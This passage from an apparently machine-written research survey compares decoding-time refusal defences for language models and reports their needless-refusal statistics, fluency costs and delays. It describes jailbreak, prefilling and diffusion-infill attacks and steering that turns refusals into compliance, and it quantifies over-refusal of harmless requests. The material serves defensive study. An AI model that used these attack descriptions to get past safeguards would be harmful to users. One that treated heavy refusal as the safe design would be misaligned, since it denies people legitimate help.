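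The columns do not measure exactly the same thing for every method. For the original and retrained models, the researchers looked for refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens, which could miss an unusually worded refusal. For the probe, they used its classification. The probe's 0.4% on XSTest covers only the answers it would interrupt and excludes the model's own needless refusals.

The near-perfect score may also partly reflect the probe recognising one model's style, because a GPT model that the researchers had fine-tuned to be harmful wrote both the long test answers and the harmful examples used to train the probe. However, the probe also worked on text that the tested models wrote themselves under jailbreaks. On Gemma-2-9B, four attacks succeeded more than half the time on average without a defence and 2% of the time with the probe checking every 25 tokens. Recovery training barely helped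 against paraphrasing attacks on this model, and AutoDAN's success rate rose from 92% to 94%.

The probe was also more robust to fine-tuning than the retrained model's refusals. Fifty steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions cut those refusals from 90% to 10% when 100 tokens were supplied, but the probe still caught more than 99% of these attacks after 1,000 steps. Fine-tuning seems to remove the model's tendency to refuse more easily than the internal signs of harm that the probe detects.

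The rethinking version needs no access to hidden states, so it can also work through some commercial services. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model that accepted prefilled answers, refused less than 25% of the time when its answer was prefilled with 100 harmful tokens. Reinserting the header raised this above 95%, even with 500 prefilled tokens. Attackers did not need to know the harmful content in advance, because 100 to 200 tokens of generic filler were enough to get detailed answers from the unprotected model.

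### Which of these methods steer logits?

| Method | What changes the answer | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery training | New weights | Retraining |
| SSD | Combined probabilities at every token | Logit steering |
| SafeThinker | A fixed refusal, a retrained twin or two steered tokens | All three types, depending on the request |
| Value-filtered decoding | Removal of tokens likely to end badly | Logit steering |
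| SEA | Repeated changes to the logits at all positions | Logit steering of the whole answer |
| Any-Depth Alignment, rethinking | A refusal written in a temporary copy | Detection followed by a stop |
| Any-Depth Alignment, probe | A classifier's verdict | Detection followed by a stop |

Detection therefore accounts for the near-100% results at 500 tokens. The prefilling tests of logit steering stopped at 40 tokens for SSD and SafeThinker and at seven for SEA, so they give no direct evidence about steering 500 tokens into an answer.

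Detection can also let harmful text through when the user sees the answer as the model writes it. With a check every 100 tokens, up to 99 harmful tokens can appear before the answer stops. More frequent checks reduce that number and add little delay with the probe, which takes about 25 milliseconds per check regardless of the answer's length. An operator could also hold back each block of text until it passes the check. Steering can act before the first harmful token appears and can direct the model towards a useful answer instead of cutting it off, but only if the expert or the forecast detects the danger in time.

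## What does steering cost in fluency, needless refusals and speed?

When a method steers only the opening of an answer, the main drawback is usually needless refusals. Changing two tokens adds little delay and hardly affects fluency, but it can make the model refuse a harmless question. Steering every token takes more computation and can also make the text less fluent.

### Why a constant push refuses harmless requests

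By the odds rule, a fixed bonus multiplies the odds of refusal by the same factor for every request. Most requests are harmless, so even a small rise in their refusal rate can produce many more needless refusals than useful ones.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful. Without steering, the model opens with a refusal token on 20% of the harmful requests and 0.1% of the harmless ones. A bonus of 5 raises these figures to about 97% and 13%. If every refusal opening leads to a refusal, the results are:

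| Bonus | Harmful requests refused (of 10) | Harmless requests refused (of 990) | Share of refusals that are needless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1 | 33% |
| 1 | 4.0 | 3 | 40% |
| 3 | 8.3 | 20 | 70% |
| 5 | 9.7 | 128 | 93% |

Raising the bonus from 3 to 5 stops 1.4 more harmful requests and refuses about 108 more harmless ones.

Harmless requests don't all have the same chance of a refusal before steering. Suppose 100 of them sound alarming and have a 1% chance of a refusal opening, while the other 890 have a 0.01% chance, so the average is still about 0.1%. With a logit bonus of 5, the model refuses 60 of the 100 alarming-sounding requests but only 13 of the rest. The overall rate of needless refusals is about 7%, which greatly understates the effect on people who ask about medicines, crime or computer security.

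### What SafeDecoding does to ordinary answers

SafeDecoding's push depends on how far the expert disagrees with the original model, so it should leave most harmless requests alone. In the original tests by Xu and colleagues, it barely changed the MT-Bench score on Vicuna and lowered it from 6.38 to 6.07 on Llama-2. When Fang and colleagues repeated the test on newer models, with a DeepSeek model as judge, the cost differed sharply between the two:

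| Test | Llama-3-8B, unsteered | Llama-3-8B, steered | Qwen2.5-7B, unsteered | Qwen2.5-7B, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (1 to 10) | 6.56 | 5.80 | 7.01 | 7.01 |
| Writing database queries | 97.0% | 92.3% | 95.4% | 93.4% |
| Arithmetic (GSM8K) | 72.3% | 72.2% | 88.7% | 89.1% |

SafeDecoding had the lowest MT-Bench score of the six defences compared on Llama-3-8B, but the highest on Qwen2.5-7B. If each needless refusal scored 1 and all other answers kept their scores, the drop on Llama-3-8B would mean that steering turned about one answer in seven into a refusal. Slightly worse answers throughout the test would give the same average, so we can't tell from the score alone which happened.

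The difference between the models may come from their experts. If Llama-3-8B's expert is more cautious, that would explain both its lower MT-Bench score and its better protection against attacks in the same study.

Xu and colleagues also rated the answers to 800 instructions on a scale of 1 to 5. On Vicuna, steering lowered helpfulness from 4.25 to 4.07 and depth from 3.92 to 3.71. Clarity rose slightly, from 4.78 to 4.84, as did factual accuracy, from 4.34 to 4.40. The losses therefore look more like a result of caution than of less fluent writing.

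MT-Bench covers eight kinds of task, including writing, mathematics and coding. None is devoted to harmless questions that sound dangerous, so a steered model could refuse most such questions and still score well.

### Harmless questions that sound dangerous

In 2026, Howard and colleagues tested SafeDecoding on such questions to compare it with their own method, refusal-gated decoding. They ran Llama-3.1-8B at a temperature of 2 on three datasets that mix harmful and harmless requests. Three judge models voted on whether each answer was a refusal.

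| Collection | Sampling alone | SafeDecoding | Refusal-gated decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful requests refused** | | | |
| JailbreakBench | 86.3% | 99.7% | 92.3% |
| XSTest | 91.3% | 98.1% | 96.3% |
| WildJailbreak | 71.9% | 93.4% | 75.7% |
| **Harmless requests answered** | | | |
| JailbreakBench | 88.1% | 33.9% | 86.4% |
| XSTest | 88.5% | 56.2% | 86.5% |
| WildJailbreak | 93.0% | 70.9% | 91.9% |

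SafeDecoding refused the largest share of harmful requests in every collection, but it also left between 29% and 66% of the harmless ones unanswered. The trade-off was most favourable on WildJailbreak, where steering raised refusals of harmful requests by 21 percentage points compared with sampling alone and lowered answers to harmless ones by 22. If 10 of 1,000 requests were harmful, the model would refuse about two more harmful requests and answer 219 fewer harmless ones. An ordinary service would lose fewer answers, since most of its harmless requests look less like harmful ones than WildJailbreak's do.

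The comparison has a serious weakness because the expert did not match the model. No official expert existed for Llama-3.1-8B, so the researchers used one made from the earlier Llama-3-8B. SafeDecoding triples the gap between the expert's predictions and the model's, so it also magnifies differences between the two Llama versions that are unrelated to safety. The researchers also computed the steering from each model's 20 most likely tokens, and in a pilot run these lists shared too few tokens on 21% of the steered steps.

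The high temperature is a less likely explanation for the lost answers, because the software chose the two steered tokens without randomness and temperature affected only what followed. Timing results also support this. SafeDecoding refused about 63% of the JailbreakBench requests that the model normally answers, usually in around 30 tokens. The typical reply took 28% of the usual time at a temperature of 1 and 32% at a temperature of 2, which suggests that such refusals were about as common at both settings.

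### Refusal-gated decoding

Refusal-gated decoding addresses the fact that random sampling can lose refusals the model would otherwise give. A temperature of 2 divides the logits by 2, which takes the square root of the odds between any two tokens. If a refusal opening is favored 99 to 1 over its only alternative at a temperature of 1, it is favored only about 10 to 1 at a temperature of 2, and the model chooses the alternative 9% of the time instead of 1%. High temperature also weakens steering if the software adds the steering bonus to the logits before dividing by the temperature. At a temperature of 2, a bonus of 5 then has the effect of only 2.5.

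Howard and colleagues tested seven models with up to 27 billion parameters. When sampled at a temperature of 2, the models still refused an average of 91.9% of the requests they had refused under greedy decoding. But in ten tries, between 14.5% and 38% of the refused requests, depending on the model, got at least one coherent answer that wasn't a refusal.

The method makes a short greedy trial before it samples:

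1. The model starts an answer greedily. After each of the first three tokens, the software checks whether the text could still be the start of a known refusal. "I" passes this check, but "I think" does not.
2. If the text stops matching, the software throws the trial away and samples a fresh answer from the original prompt.
3. If the text keeps matching, the model continues greedily. The user gets this answer if it still matches a known refusal when it ends or reaches the length limit.

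The list of known refusals contains common phrases plus 2 to 20 phrases learned from each model. The researchers kept a learned phrase only if at least 98% of the training answers containing it were refusals.

This method never changes a probability, so it is not logit steering. When the software discards the trial, the final answer has exactly the same distribution as ordinary sampling, with no loss of fluency or variety. In every test, the software discarded the trial for at least 98.1% of the requests that a model normally answered.

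At a temperature of 2, gating kept 98.3% of refusals on average. The share of refused requests that were answered at least once in ten tries fell to between 1.5% and 12%. Such a short trial works because few refusals open by agreeing to help. Among 8,512 greedy refusals, the researchers found only 31 that the method missed because of such an opening.

Gating preserves whether the model answers or refuses under greedy decoding, even when that result is wrong. It cannot block harmful requests that the model answers under greedy decoding, so it refused far fewer WildJailbreak requests than SafeDecoding did. It also keeps needless refusals that random sampling would sometimes have avoided. On Gemma-4-E4B, the share of harmless JailbreakBench requests that got an answer fell from 76.6% to 68.5%.

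Temperature also changes how models word their refusals. Qwen2.5-7B opened 75.8% of its refusals of harmful requests with a stock phrase at a temperature of 1, and 51.1% at a temperature of 2. A judge that searches only for stock phrases would therefore miss many real refusals at high temperature and make the model look less safe than it is.

### How researchers measure fluency

A clear and grammatical refusal is fluent even if it is needless, so fluency needs its own measure. The usual one is perplexity, which expresses how surprising a language model finds a text. For a text of T tokens it is

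perplexity = exp( −(1/T) · Σ log p(token | earlier tokens) )

A perplexity of 20 means that the text's tokens were as hard for the model to predict, on average, as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Researchers usually compute the perplexity of steered text with the unsteered model.

If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 50%, 25%, 50% and 25%, the text's perplexity is 2.8. If steering replaces the first token with one that had a probability of 0.1%, and the other probabilities stay the same, perplexity rises to 13.4. But in a 300-token answer, two such replacements raise it by only 4%. Steering only the opening therefore has little effect on perplexity, even when it turns a helpful answer into a refusal.

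### What happens when steering acts at every step

A bonus that applies at every position can fill a text with the words it boosts. Suppose "I", which begins most refusals, normally has a 0.5% chance at each position. Adding 5 to its logit every time raises that to 43%, so the model would write "I" almost every other word.

Ahmed (2026), in *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection*, tested 14 strengths of steering, applied at every decoding step. The steering targeted writing style, not safety. Ahmed counted which words follow one another in *Don Quixote*, news headlines and scientific abstracts, then used the counts to adjust the logits of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. The model wrote 256 tokens for each of 20 prompts at each strength.

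With *Don Quixote*, average perplexity fell from 43 without steering to 21 at a strength of 0.1, then rose above 1,500 at 0.8 and above 2,400 at 1. It reached 27,000 with the news headlines. With the scientific abstracts, it exceeded 6,000 at a strength of only 0.15. Stronger steering did not improve the style, and asking the model to write like Cervantes worked better.

The published formula probably explains part of this failure. It adds the logarithm of a word's probability in the chosen texts, which is never positive, to that word's logit and leaves words missing from the table unchanged. It therefore lowers the logits of words that belong to the style and makes other words relatively more likely. Consistent with this, the share of generated tokens that are common in news headlines fell from 83% to 45% as the strength rose to 0.9. The experiment shows how much damage a poorly chosen adjustment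 can do when applied at every step, but a better one might be usable at higher strengths.

The samples also show why a fair test of fluency needs a measure of repetition as well as perplexity. At a strength of 0.4, one story repeats the same sentences about rain and waves, yet its perplexity is 1.4, lower than the unsteered story's 1.9. At 0.6, a story in which a character says "You're welcome" over and over has a perplexity of 1.7. Once a phrase has appeared several times, the model assigns a high probability to another repetition, which lowers perplexity.

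*A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) varied the share of token positions it steered to reduce toxicity in Gemma 2-2B, and found that perplexity and repetition rose steadily as that share grew. Steering fewer positions usually required a stronger push at each one to get the same effect. The study did not test refusals, but its results fit the case for a short steering window, where a strong push affects only a few tokens.

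Steering can also break text by flattening the next-token distribution. At its usual strength, ROSE has the same effect as sampling at temperature 2 when its two prompts lead to the same predictions. Howard and colleagues found that at this temperature, Llama-3.1-8B produced garbled text 99.97% of the time with its default sampling settings. The model wrote coherently only after they used a stricter rule for removing unlikely tokens.

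### Limiting changes to likely tokens

One way to protect fluency is to promote only tokens that are already among the model's most likely. Suppose a list contains 1,000 words that suit a desired style but not the current sentence, each with a probability of 0.001%. Together they have a 1% chance of coming next. Adding a bonus of 5 to each of their logits raises that to 60%, so the model would more often than not choose a word that doesn't fit. If the bonus applies only to the model's 100 most likely tokens, these words don't receive it.

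SWAI, a method by An and colleagues, compares labelled texts, such as polite and impolite requests, and scores each token by how much more common it is in the desired kind. At each decoding step, it takes the model's 100 most likely tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 with the highest scores. This makes each of those 50 about 4.5 times as likely relative to tokens whose logits were not raised.

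The perplexities on Llama-3.1-8B were mixed:

| Task | Prompting | GeDi | DExperts | SWAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing at a chosen reading level | 12.0 | 11.9 | 13.1 | 8.9 |
| Writing at a chosen level of politeness | 18.6 | 52.0 | 15.6 | 25.9 |

SWAI controlled style more accurately than the other methods on both tasks, but it had the lowest perplexity only on reading level. The decoder penalised repeated three-token sequences, which may have prevented loops like those in Ahmed's samples.

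Even within this limit, too large a bonus reduced accuracy. With a bonus of 1, GPT-4o judged 65% of texts to be at the intended reading level. This rose to 85% at 1.5, then fell at 2 and 2.5. An and colleagues think the larger bonuses led the model to produce words that fitted the context less well, but they report only accuracy for these settings, not perplexity.

Strong steering also magnifies errors in the signal that guides it. For methods that multiply each token's probability by exp(λ · value), Einbinder and colleagues show that an error of 0.1 in the forecast value can move up to 10% of the probability to the wrong tokens at λ = 2, and up to 46% at λ = 10. In their own method, value-filtered decoding, an error matters only if it moves a token's forecast value across the filter's threshold.

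Steering can suppress harmless words. In the toxicity data that An and colleagues used, the 50 tokens most strongly linked to toxic text include insults, swear words and sexual terms, but also punctuation marks and ordinary words such as "black", "woman", "women", "she" and "her". When SWAI steers towards non-toxic text, these ordinary words would usually not receive the bonus, so the model would mention women and Black people less often.

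Albert Xu and colleagues found in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) that detoxified models became worse at handling African American English and text that mentions minority groups. Refusal steering promotes refusal words instead of suppressing such text, but an expert that had learned the same associations could lead to more needless refusals of requests from these groups.

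### Delay and memory

Steering two tokens takes little extra time. Xu and colleagues found that it increased the average time per token by 7% on Vicuna and 3% on Llama-2. The relative delay is larger for a long prompt with a short answer, because the expert reads the whole prompt but predicts only two tokens.

Howard and colleagues timed whole replies on Llama-3.1-8B, for requests that the model normally answers:

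| Method | Added time |
|---|---|
| SafeDecoding | 4% |
| Refusal-gated decoding | 2.3% |
| Refusal-gated decoding that first reads the model's activations | 0.2% |
| Checking the prompt with Llama Guard 4 | About 12% |
| Checking the prompt with Shieldstral, a smaller classifier | About 2% |
| Writing a full greedy answer before sampling | About 99% |

The version that reads activations saves time by skipping the greedy trial when a simple classifier predicts with high confidence that the model will not refuse. A classifier that checks the prompt can take more or less time than SafeDecoding, so speed alone is not a general reason to prefer steering. A defence that refuses too much can also look fast when whole replies are timed, because its replies are short, as SafeDecoding's are on JailbreakBench.

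Methods that steer the whole answer with a second model or prompt need an extra model run for every token. If both runs happen in turn on the same processor, the answer takes about twice as long. A second processor can shorten the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding is an exception because it shortened the time per token.

The extra memory needed depends on how much the main model and the expert share. An 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a separate expert of the same size adds another 16. SafeDecoding and SafeThinker both train their experts with LoRA, so software that can switch the added weights on and off needs only one copy of the main weights. Howard and colleagues built their expert on a different version of Llama, so they could not share weights and ran it on a second graphics processor. Fang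 and colleagues note that SafeThinker's expert takes extra memory, which could limit its use on small devices. ROSE needs only one model, but it must store intermediate results for two prompts as the answer grows.

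## Does it carry over to models that reason first or do not write left to right?

Refusal steering that targets the first generated tokens does not carry over directly to either kind of model. A reasoning model works through the request in a chain of thought before answering, so its first tokens are not the start of the answer. A diffusion language model can fill in the end of an answer before the beginning, so its first tokens can appear anywhere in the answer. In both kinds of model, a few early tokens can still determine whether the answer is safe, but they are not always the tokens that standard methods promote.

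### Where the steering window lands

An ordinary chat model starts its answer directly after the user's request. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, point out that whether such a model refuses must be determined at that boundary, because its first token may already be "Sorry" or "Sure". SafeDecoding and D-STT both depend on this. A reasoning model first writes its chain of thought between two special markers and starts its answer after the second, often hundreds of tokens later.

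The reasoning also tends to open with stock words, but not refusal words. In *REACT*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recorded 819 chains of thought that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B wrote in response to harmful requests. The model is small and was trained to imitate the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The most common opening was "Okay, so I'm". The first token was "Okay" 85% of the time, and the second was always a comma, so a two-token steering window would usually cover only "Okay,".

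Few researchers have tested logit steering on reasoning models directly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningGuard*, ran SafeDecoding with its default settings on two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. These are the shares of final answers that their judges rated as harmful:

| Test | R1-Qwen-7B, unsteered | R1-Qwen-7B, steered | R1-Llama-8B, unsteered | R1-Llama-8B, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
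| AdvBench | 32% | 40% | 22% | 28% |
| SorryBench | 86% | 71% | 75% | 75% |
| GCG | 46% | 40% | 22% | 18% |
| PAIR | 46% | 34% | 42% | 46% |
| AutoRAN | 22% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Mousetrap | 46% | 26% | 74% | 68% |
| Average | 46.4% | 37.7% | 41.8% | 41.8% |

On average, steering made no difference to the Llama model. On the Qwen model, about two-thirds of the improvement came from SorryBench and Mousetrap, an attack that uses cipher-like prompts. Most of the tests had only 50 requests, so a change of eight percentage points means four answers. Wang and colleagues, who were proposing a rival defence, argue that the first tokens usually belong to a passage that restates the problem, so steering them rarely changes the outcome. Their explanation fits the REACT data. If the expert model were trained on refusals that include reasoning, it would also begin with "Okay,", and SafeDecoding would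 have almost no difference to amplify.

Some newer tests leave this gap open even though they use a model that can reason. Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Please refuse to answer me!*, steer the first few tokens by adding or subtracting the effect of an extreme refusal prompt. On Qwen3-8B, this reduced refusals of harmless requests from 15% to 8% and left refusals of harmful ones almost unchanged. But they switched off the model's thinking mode, so the first tokens were again the start of the answer.

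### Steering the reasoning

Steering could work on the reasoning if applied at the right token. Zhang and colleagues added a learned direction to the hidden activations of R1-Llama-8B once, at the third token of its reasoning. In 94% of the cases they checked, this changed the next word from "I" to "the". To test how much that word mattered, they compared three interventions on 273 harmful requests. Without any intervention, both the reasoning and the answer were safe about 30% of the time.

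| Intervention | Change in fully safe outputs |
|---|---|
| Edit the activations and let the next word change | +50.7 points |
| Change only the next word | +49.6 points |
| Edit the activations but keep the original next word | −0.2 points |

Changing one word gave about 98% of the benefit. This is the closest available evidence on what logit steering could achieve inside the reasoning, because a large enough logit bias could force the same word.

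The word is not a refusal token, though. "Okay, so I" usually leads to "I'm trying to figure out", as if the task were the model's own, while "Okay, so the" probably leads to a remark about what the user wants. Yamaguchi and colleagues found the same contrast with whole sentences. The model complied in almost all of 15 attempts when they started its reasoning with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", but refused every time when they started it with "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft".

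A standard list of refusal tokens could therefore do harm here. "I" opens most refusals in ordinary models, but at the fourth token of this model's reasoning it leads towards compliance. An expert model could learn to favour "the" instead, but the steering window would have to reach the fourth token.

Much of this model's unsafe output seems to come from the way it usually opens its reasoning. Starting the reasoning with "First," instead raised the share of fully safe outputs from 28% to 64%, and "First, let me think." raised it to 78%, although neither phrase mentions safety. Editing the activations after these openings added at most 12 percentage points.

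Other reasoning models may depend less on their first few words. Qwen3-8B was already safe about 80% of the time, and Zhang and colleagues' best edit raised that by only six points. Yamaguchi and colleagues studied requests for which different chains of thought led to different outcomes. The first sentence often determined the outcome in R1-Llama-8B, but the outcome emerged more gradually in GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason about safety rules.

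Still, the early part of the reasoning is usually the best place to intervene. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) stopped four open models after 20% of their reasoning and sampled eight final answers from each partial chain. The eight answers nearly always agreed on whether to refuse. A classifier could predict the outcome fairly well from the hidden state at the first reasoning token (AUC 0.84 to 0.95), but the token itself had almost no predictive value. Software with access only to the tokens would therefore have little basis for deciding which requests to steer at the first token.

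Wang and colleagues found, using a different method, that intervening too early has a drawback. They inserted a reminder into R1-Llama-8B's reasoning, starting with "Wait", to consider whether it should be answering at all. The last column is a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the model answers harmless questions and refuses harmful ones.

| Position of the reminder | Harmful answers, SorryBench | Score on XSTest |
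|---|---|---|
| Start of the reasoning | 24% | 0.56 |
| After the first sentence | 45% | 0.84 |
| Where the model finishes restating the request | 16% | 0.81 |

A reminder at the start made the model refuse too often, while one after the restatement gave better protection and far fewer needless refusals. The best position varies between requests, so Wang and colleagues use the model's attention patterns to find it. A steering window with a fixed number of tokens could not adjust to this variation.

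Steering can still be limited to the first few steps when a model reasons before answering. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) inserts "Wait, think safely" whenever a separate reward model rates a reasoning step as unsafe. In models that reason about images and text, doing this only within the first one to three steps removed most successful attacks. "Wait, think again" did not work, so interrupting the model was not enough without a cue about safety. Each step is longer than a token, and a logit method would have to promote a whole phrase to have the same effect.

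### Steering the final answer, or both

The other option is to wait for the marker that ends the reasoning and start the steering window there. Ordinary refusal tokens suit this position, and the methods would need little change. But steering only the answer leaves any harmful reasoning in place, which matters if users can read it. Without a defence, 55% of R1-Llama-8B's chains of thought on SorryBench were harmful. The refusal would also have to follow long reasoning that may already contain a plan for a helpful answer.

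Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, show how strongly existing reasoning can resist steering. They took 100 harmful requests that R1-Llama-8B refused and steered its hidden activations towards compliance. They varied what happened to the reasoning:

| Set-up | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|
| Steering, with the original reasoning held fixed | 39% to 43% |
| Steering, with the reasoning removed | 70% |
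| Steering, with new reasoning written under steering | 94% |
| No steering, with the reasoning written under steering put in place of the original | 48% |

The figures in the first row are the best results for two versions of the steering direction. With the original reasoning in place, steering reversed fewer than half of the refusals. Yang and colleagues describe this as much weaker than the effect earlier studies found in models that answer immediately, though they did not test such a model. Steering reversed more refusals when the original reasoning was removed, and more still when the model wrote new reasoning under steering. The new reasoning alone still reversed 48% of refusals after the steering stopped.

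If steering towards refusal works in a similar way, steering both the reasoning and the answer should protect much better than steering either one alone. An operator would need two steering windows and would have to promote different words in each. An expert model would have to read the whole chain of thought before steering the answer.

This is only indirect evidence about logits, because Yang and colleagues changed hidden activations throughout the text. They also tested only one model and pushed it towards compliance. A logit bias can force any first word of the answer, so it might override the reasoning more easily at that point. But if the bias covers only a short window, the model then continues from reasoning that favours compliance. No published test appears to compare logit steering on the reasoning alone, on the answer alone and on both.

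Such a test would also need a good judge. Yang and colleagues labelled 50 of the model's responses by hand and found that a search for stock phrases detected only 36% of the refusals.

### How diffusion models write

A diffusion language model starts with a row of blank positions and fills them in over many passes, called denoising steps. At each step, it predicts a probability distribution over tokens for every position. The software then fixes the tokens at some positions and leaves the others blank. At the next step, the model predicts the remaining blanks again, using all the text fixed so far, including text that comes after them.

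Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, separated the effect of when a token appears from the effect of where it appears. Before the first step, they placed a short phrase at different points in a 128-token answer. They did this with two versions of LLaDA-8B, a base version and one trained to follow instructions, which normally refuses harmful requests:

| Position of the phrase in the answer | Attack success, base version with "I'm sorry, I can't help you." | Attack success, instruction-trained version with "Sure, here are the following steps:" |
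|---|---|---|
| No phrase | 86% | 1% |
| 1% | 8% | 94% |
| 12.5% | 17% | 72% |
| 25% | 35% | 51% |
| 50% | 35% | 38% |
| 75% | 42% | 30% |

The start of the answer still has the most influence, as in ordinary models. But a refusal placed three-quarters of the way through also halved the base model's harmful answers, because the model could take it into account while writing the text before it. Attackers can use the same property by placing harmful text anywhere in the answer and having the model fill in the gaps, as the DIJA attack does.

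Timing also matters. Committing "sorry" or "can't" at one of the earliest steps, whenever either was the model's top prediction for some position, made the base models' answers safer. Doing so at a single step after step 8 had little effect.

### Refusals that appear and then fade

Diffusion models usually show a refusal signal while generating an unsafe answer. Wang and colleagues tracked a set of refusal tokens across the first 16 positions of each answer. They counted a signal if any of these tokens became the leading candidate for a position, even if the software never committed it to the answer.

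| Model and outcome | Runs with a refusal signal | Runs that committed a refusal token | Average persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, unsafe | 98% | 4% | 7.4 steps |
| LLaDA, safe | 100% | 98% | 21.3 steps |
| Dream, unsafe | 96% | 2% | 4.9 steps |
| Dream, safe | 100% | 100% | 18.8 steps |

A refusal signal appeared in almost every run, so its presence did not separate safe answers from unsafe ones, but its persistence did. Persistence is the largest number of consecutive steps before commitment in which the refusal tokens' combined probability stayed above the level usual for harmless prompts. That level is low, about 0.6% on LLaDA, so a signal could persist even when the refusal tokens were not close to being selected.

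The refusal signal's persistence may be partly a result of the outcome rather than its cause. If the software commits "Sure" early, the signal can no longer persist at that position. The experiments that committed tokens at chosen steps are better evidence that commitment itself affects safety.

### Why one push may not be enough

If logit steering causes a left-to-right model to select "Sorry", the word stays in the text. In a diffusion model, "Sorry" can be the top prediction at one step without being committed to the text. The model then recalculates its predictions from the committed text, which the steering has not changed, so the effect of the steering disappears.

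Suppose the software commits a token only when its probability exceeds 90%, and "Sorry" has a 10% probability at the first position. Adding 3 to its logit raises that to 69%, so the position stays blank. If the operator adds this bias only once, "Sorry" falls back to about 10% at the next step. If the operator adds it at every step, the software will commit "Sorry" as soon as its unsteered probability reaches about 31%. A single bias of 5 would also work, because it raises the probability to 94%. A method that biases refusal tokens only once must therefore do so early, with a bias large enough for the software to commit one immediately.

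A strong early push also risks needless refusals, so Wang and colleagues' method, Refusal-Aware Early Commitment, commits a refusal token only if the signal lasts for three steps in a row and clearly exceeds the probability of words such as "Sure". On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, it reduced attack success from 29% to 23% on LLaDA and from 10% to 5% on Dream. With DIJA, attack success fell from 41% to 34% on LLaDA and from 27% to 13% on Dream. Accuracy in arithmetic and news classification hardly changed, but neither task measures needless refusals.

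The modest gain on LLaDA shows that an answer can be hard to make safe even when a refusal signal briefly appears. Sometimes the software has already committed harmful text elsewhere. Lee, Han and Kim (2026) found in *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* that in successful jailbreaks of LLaDA, 80% of tokens that looked risky when committed still looked risky 32 steps later. Their method steers hidden activations at every step, with a strength that depends on the current level of risk. If a classifier finds the first block of text unsafe, the software blanks out that block and part of the prompt, and the model writes the block again. This reduced the success rate of a simple prefix attack on one set of requests from 33% to 1%, but DIJA's success rate fell only from 86% to 63%.
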